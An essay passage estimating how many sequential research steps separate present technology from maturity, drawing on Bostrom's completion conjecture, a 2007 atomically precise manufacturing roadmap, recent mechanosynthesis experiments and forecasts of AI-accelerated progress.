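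The electronics company Huawei, which helps to coordinate the EUV project, is also trying to improve its chips without EUV. It has begun to arrange their parts so that signals travel shorter distances, and expects this to give transistor densities by 2031 comparable to those of a 1.4-nanometre process, well above those of the most advanced chips now in production. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Huawei is pursuing both approaches because the main processors in phones still benefit most from finer lithography.

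## How many steps might remain before technology is mature?

China's lithography engineers know that the machine they want is possible, because ASML sells one. There is no such example of mature technology, so anyone estimating how far away it is must start from what physical law allows and then guess the route.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested in *The Future of Humanity* that technology will eventually mature. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will in time obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

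Research priorities affect which capabilities arrive first, but Bostrom expects the neglected ones to arrive too. Either someone will find an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a stronger version than Bostrom's, covering every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's wording covers only important capabilities and requires only one way of obtaining each, so a civilization that can store energy cheaply does not also have to invent every possible battery.

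The conjecture could be false, because some capability might need a technology that is physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or one that researchers could develop but never do. Bostrom points out that if each step is feasible by itself, a long series of difficult steps would mean only a long wait. A hugely complex system would be a worse obstacle if it tolerated no errors and engineers could not test its parts separately.

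The conjecture sets no date. It would be just as true if completion took 50,000 years as if it took 50.

### The number of steps and the shortest step

Suppose that a single chain of steps separates present technology from maturity, and that every step takes the same time.

| Consecutive steps | One day each | One month each | One year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 month | 2.5 years | 30 years |
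| 300 | 10 months | 25 years | 300 years |
| 3,000 | 8 years | 250 years | 3,000 years |

The count itself depends on what the forecaster calls a step, since a year of laboratory work could be one step or twelve.

Steps may also get faster, because each advance can provide better tools for the next. If the first step takes a year and each later step takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series takes ten years in total. In general, the total is the length of the first step divided by the fraction by which each step shrinks, so if steps shrink by 1%, the total is 100 years.

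In the ten-year example, the first 22 steps take nine years and all the remaining steps take place in the tenth. The 300th step would have to take less than a microsecond, which is too short for almost any experiment. A more realistic calculation sets a minimum duration for each step.

| Consecutive steps | No minimum | Minimum of one day | Minimum of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.6 years | 9.6 years | 9.7 years |
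| 300 | 10 years | 10.6 years | 32 years |
| 3,000 | 10 years | 18 years | 257 years |

If each step takes at least one month, 300 steps take about 32 years. The first 24 steps, which are still getting shorter, take 9 years, and the other 276 take 23 years at one month each. The minimum step time can matter more than the number of steps. A civilization with 3,000 steps left and a minimum of one day would finish 14 years before one with 300 steps left and a minimum of one month.

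The minimum duration may differ between steps. If only one step in ten had a minimum of a month and the rest could keep getting shorter, 300 steps would take about 12 years instead of 32. A forecaster would therefore do better to count the slow steps, such as growing animals or building factories, than to count every step.

### A roadmap for building with atoms

Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) attempts to lay out the route to one advanced technology. Eric Drexler, who proposed design-ahead, helped lead the project. Its goal was to develop productive nanosystems, molecular machines that follow programmed instructions to build structures with every atom in its intended place. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells, are natural examples.

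The roadmap has two lines of development that start separately and later merge. In one, researchers use the tips of scanning probe microscopes, such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, to add or remove atoms. In the other, they design DNA and proteins that fold and fit together by themselves.

| Level | Expected date | New capability | Atoms in a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2007 | Single tips pattern crystal surfaces; DNA folds into frameworks | 100 with tips, 1 million with DNA |
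| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Arrays of tips; DNA, proteins and other parts assemble themselves | 10 million |
| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Tip arrays make varied 3D structures; artificial machines link new building blocks into chains | 100 million |
| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Molecular machines build solid materials, merging the two lines | 1 billion |
| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of these machines build complex systems | 10 billion |
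| Level 3+ | 2022–2037 or later | Very large arrays make products weighing a kilogram | 10^26 |

Existing laboratory methods should be enough to make the first artificial machines, which would work in liquid, as ribosomes do. Those machines would make parts for a second generation, which would make parts for a third. Maudslay's lathes went through tool generations of the same kind.

Much of the work within a level can go on in parallel, but the next level has to wait for the slowest part of the present one. Battelle and Foresight compare the task to chipmaking, in which light sources, etching equipment and test equipment all have to be ready together because the rest are of little use if one is missing.

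Step times varied widely even in 2007. A well-equipped laboratory could design and make a new DNA structure of a familiar type in about a day. Checking whether the atoms were in the right places was often the slowest part, partly because suitable electron microscopes were rare. More microscopes would have shortened the wait to use one, and a faster imaging method would have reduced the minimum step time.

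Going from 10 billion atoms to 10^26 at the last level requires more machines rather than more precise ones. According to the roadmap's estimate, a mechanism about 100 nanometres across could process its own weight of material in a day or less. If the machines used that output to build more machines, their total weight could double daily, and 57 doublings would turn a billion atoms into 10^26 in about two months.

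The schedule covers five levels in 15 to 30 years, or three to six years per level. Each level would contain many cycles of design, construction and testing. If each level took 50 monthly cycles, the chain would have 250 steps and take about 21 years. According to the roadmap, its later stages are speculative because their durations are hard to estimate without concrete designs.

### Progress since 2007

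In 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported progress on the line of research that uses microscope tips. Its researchers reversed the usual arrangement by scattering tall molecules on a silicon surface and holding a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule could act as a microscope tip, imaging the chip, and as a tool carrying two carbon atoms. The researchers lowered the chip until the carbon bonded to a chosen spot on it, then pulled the chip away with the two atoms attached.

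In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also attached new pairs to carbon already on the chip, which is a first step towards building outwards from the surface.

Placing a single pair succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers also made an eight-atom pattern in four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of completing all four without a fault is about 70%. At 93% per transfer, a structure that needed 100 transfers would come out right about one time in 1,000. To have a 90% chance of completing a structure that needed 1,000 transfers, they would have to reduce failures to about one in 10,000 transfers or learn to repair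 them.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) describe a much more reliable tool in a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead. To make a tool that would always remove silicon, they calculated which bonds were most likely to break, replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%. With it, they removed about ten atoms in sequence, compared with five or fewer when they used the old tool to aim for a particular arrangement. Sometimes a second atom came loose and stayed on the chip, but they could pick it up with another tool.

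The roadmap forecast arrays of tips by 2017. CBN's researchers were still perfecting single operations with single tools in 2026, so on this evidence the tip-based approach is about a decade late. The delay doesn't show that the chain of steps was longer than expected, because the roadmap recommended thousands of projects costing $1 million each and hundreds costing $10 million each, and a smaller effort would have been slower even on a short chain.

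AI has removed a lot of laboratory work from the other line. The roadmap listed protein design as a challenge because software had to search a vast number of possible sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shape a sequence will fold into. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to determine as many structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. It adds that researchers still have to test what a protein will do, because the predicted shape does not fully reveal it.

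It is also uncertain whether the last levels are possible. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has said that a donor could support efforts to reach a consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. The roadmap cites a US National Academies review that considered the error rates and energy efficiency of such systems uncertain and called for experiments.

### How fast do forecasters expect technology to advance?

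Amodei's forecast for biology is faster than the roadmap's schedule for nanotechnology. He guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a general tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. Some of these discoveries came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

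He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would require a speedup of at least a hundredfold. This is because researchers have to repeat slow experiments some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. If one round takes three months, only four consecutive rounds fit in a year, but 40 fit in ten years.

But if 1,000 years of progress needed ten times as many consecutive rounds as 100 years of progress, fitting 1,000 years into a decade would be just as hard as fitting a century into a year. Amodei's two opinions are consistent if later rounds are faster, if much of the delay occurs only once, or if most of the additional progress happens in parallel. His view that many discoveries are independent would allow the last of these.

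*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, concludes that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress across technology as a whole is more likely than not to happen within a decade. In its model, this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, still far less than the ten-million-fold growth in their conservative scenario.

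MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic assumption, suggested by Philip Trammell, in which the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 2.6 percentage points to technology's annual growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase raises that rate from 1.5% to 19.6%, a 13-fold speedup, if new ideas do not get harder to find. They acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this assumption, especially if ideas get harder to find.

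They accept that extra research might take a few years to have any effect, but think this would only postpone the fast decade. That is correct if the lag happens once. But if a century of progress includes a chain of 30 steps that each take at least six months, the chain takes at least 15 years and will not fit into a decade.

To show how fast such a decade would be, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as quickly. Only about 200 days would pass between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb test. The Manhattan Project would have three months, instead of 31, to get from the first chain reaction to the test.

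MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to such examples that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance by much more than a century's worth of progress while particle physics and medicine advanced by less. They also expect laboratories to get much more from each experiment, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to choosing experiments and analysing the results. The first reply can support a claim about a century of average progress but not one about maturity, because maturity requires every important field to finish.

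Other researchers expect a much smaller speedup. Benjamin Jones's 2.25-fold limit assumes strong bottlenecks and machines that take over no new tasks. If it applied, a century of progress would take 44 years. Bostrom cites the historian Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. The world has vastly more researchers now, so if Smil is right, adding researchers has not been enough to raise the pace of innovation. We can learn little from either argument about AI that can do every part of a researcher's job.

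Bostrom also questions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a technological singularity around 2045. Kurzweil extends exponential trends in fields such as computing, but the world economy, which also reflects progress in slower fields, takes about 20 years to double.

The forecasts could also be too cautious. AI might find a quick route to atomically precise manufacturing or build large numbers of capable robots, and either would make experiments faster too. This would lower the minimum step time, which Amodei treats as the main obstacle to a century of progress in a year.

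All these forecasts are about the rate of progress. To turn them into a date for maturity, we would need to know how much progress remains. If maturity is 1,000 years away at the present pace, a tenfold speedup still leaves 100 years. The closest thing to a count of steps is Amodei's guess that cleverer researchers could already make hundreds of major biological discoveries. But this is closer to an estimate of how much researchers could do in parallel than of how many steps must follow one another.

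### Why the chain might be short

Physical limits restrict how much technology can improve, and a few large steps can cover that range. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that a language model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Developers could close that gap with 17 successive doublings of efficiency or five tenfold improvements. The best possible software may be far more efficient than a brain, but another factor of 100,000 would only double the number of steps. Similarly, toolmakers who can place single atoms cannot arrange matter any more finely, though they may still have to work faster and make fewer mistakes.

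A few general tools may also allow advances in many fields at once. Battelle and Foresight expected productive nanosystems to lead to better computers, solar cells, medical devices and structural materials. Once the tools existed, separate teams could develop most of these at the same time. If so, the longest chain would mostly be the steps needed to make the tools, followed by a much shorter chain for each product. Bostrom's argument that better instruments make neglected technologies easy also supports this view.

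### Why the chain might be long

In the patent data discussed earlier, chains of citations within a technology seemed to lengthen by a fairly steady amount each year. If citations reflect real dependencies, and if inventors continue to need recent results, several centuries' worth of progress may contain a very long chain, even if most inventions are not on it.

One slow step can also take longer than hundreds of fast ones. Testing a treatment for ageing might require following people for 40 years, which is longer than 300 consecutive month-long steps. Amodei hopes that researchers will find reliable biological signs of ageing, so that they can tell much sooner whether a treatment works. But they would have to show that changing those signs lengthens life. In particle physics, he doubts that even superintelligent theorists could make drastically more progress without new data, although they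 might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

The hardest steps to allow for are those nobody can name yet. Los Alamos, for example, unexpectedly had to replace its gun design for a plutonium bomb. On a much smaller scale, Blue and colleagues found that removing one silicon atom left an unstable gap, and that removing a second one nearby could make the surrounding atoms rearrange. To carve a larger shape, researchers have to learn how the surface responds to each removal.

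Suppose researchers can list 100 remaining steps, and that completing a step reveals on average m further steps that they must take before moving on. Those steps can reveal more in turn, so the expected total is

100 / (1 − m).

If a list has 100 remaining steps and each completed step reveals an average of m new ones, researchers will have to complete more than 100 steps. The total is 200 on average if m is 0.5, and 1,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list does not get shorter on average, however fast the researchers work through it.

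Researchers could estimate m by comparing successive editions of a roadmap. Battelle and Foresight called their roadmap a first version and wanted researchers to revise the agenda regularly. If a later edition removed 50 completed steps from the critical path and added 25 unforeseen ones, m would be about 0.5. If it added 50, researchers would have made progress but would still have as many steps left as before.
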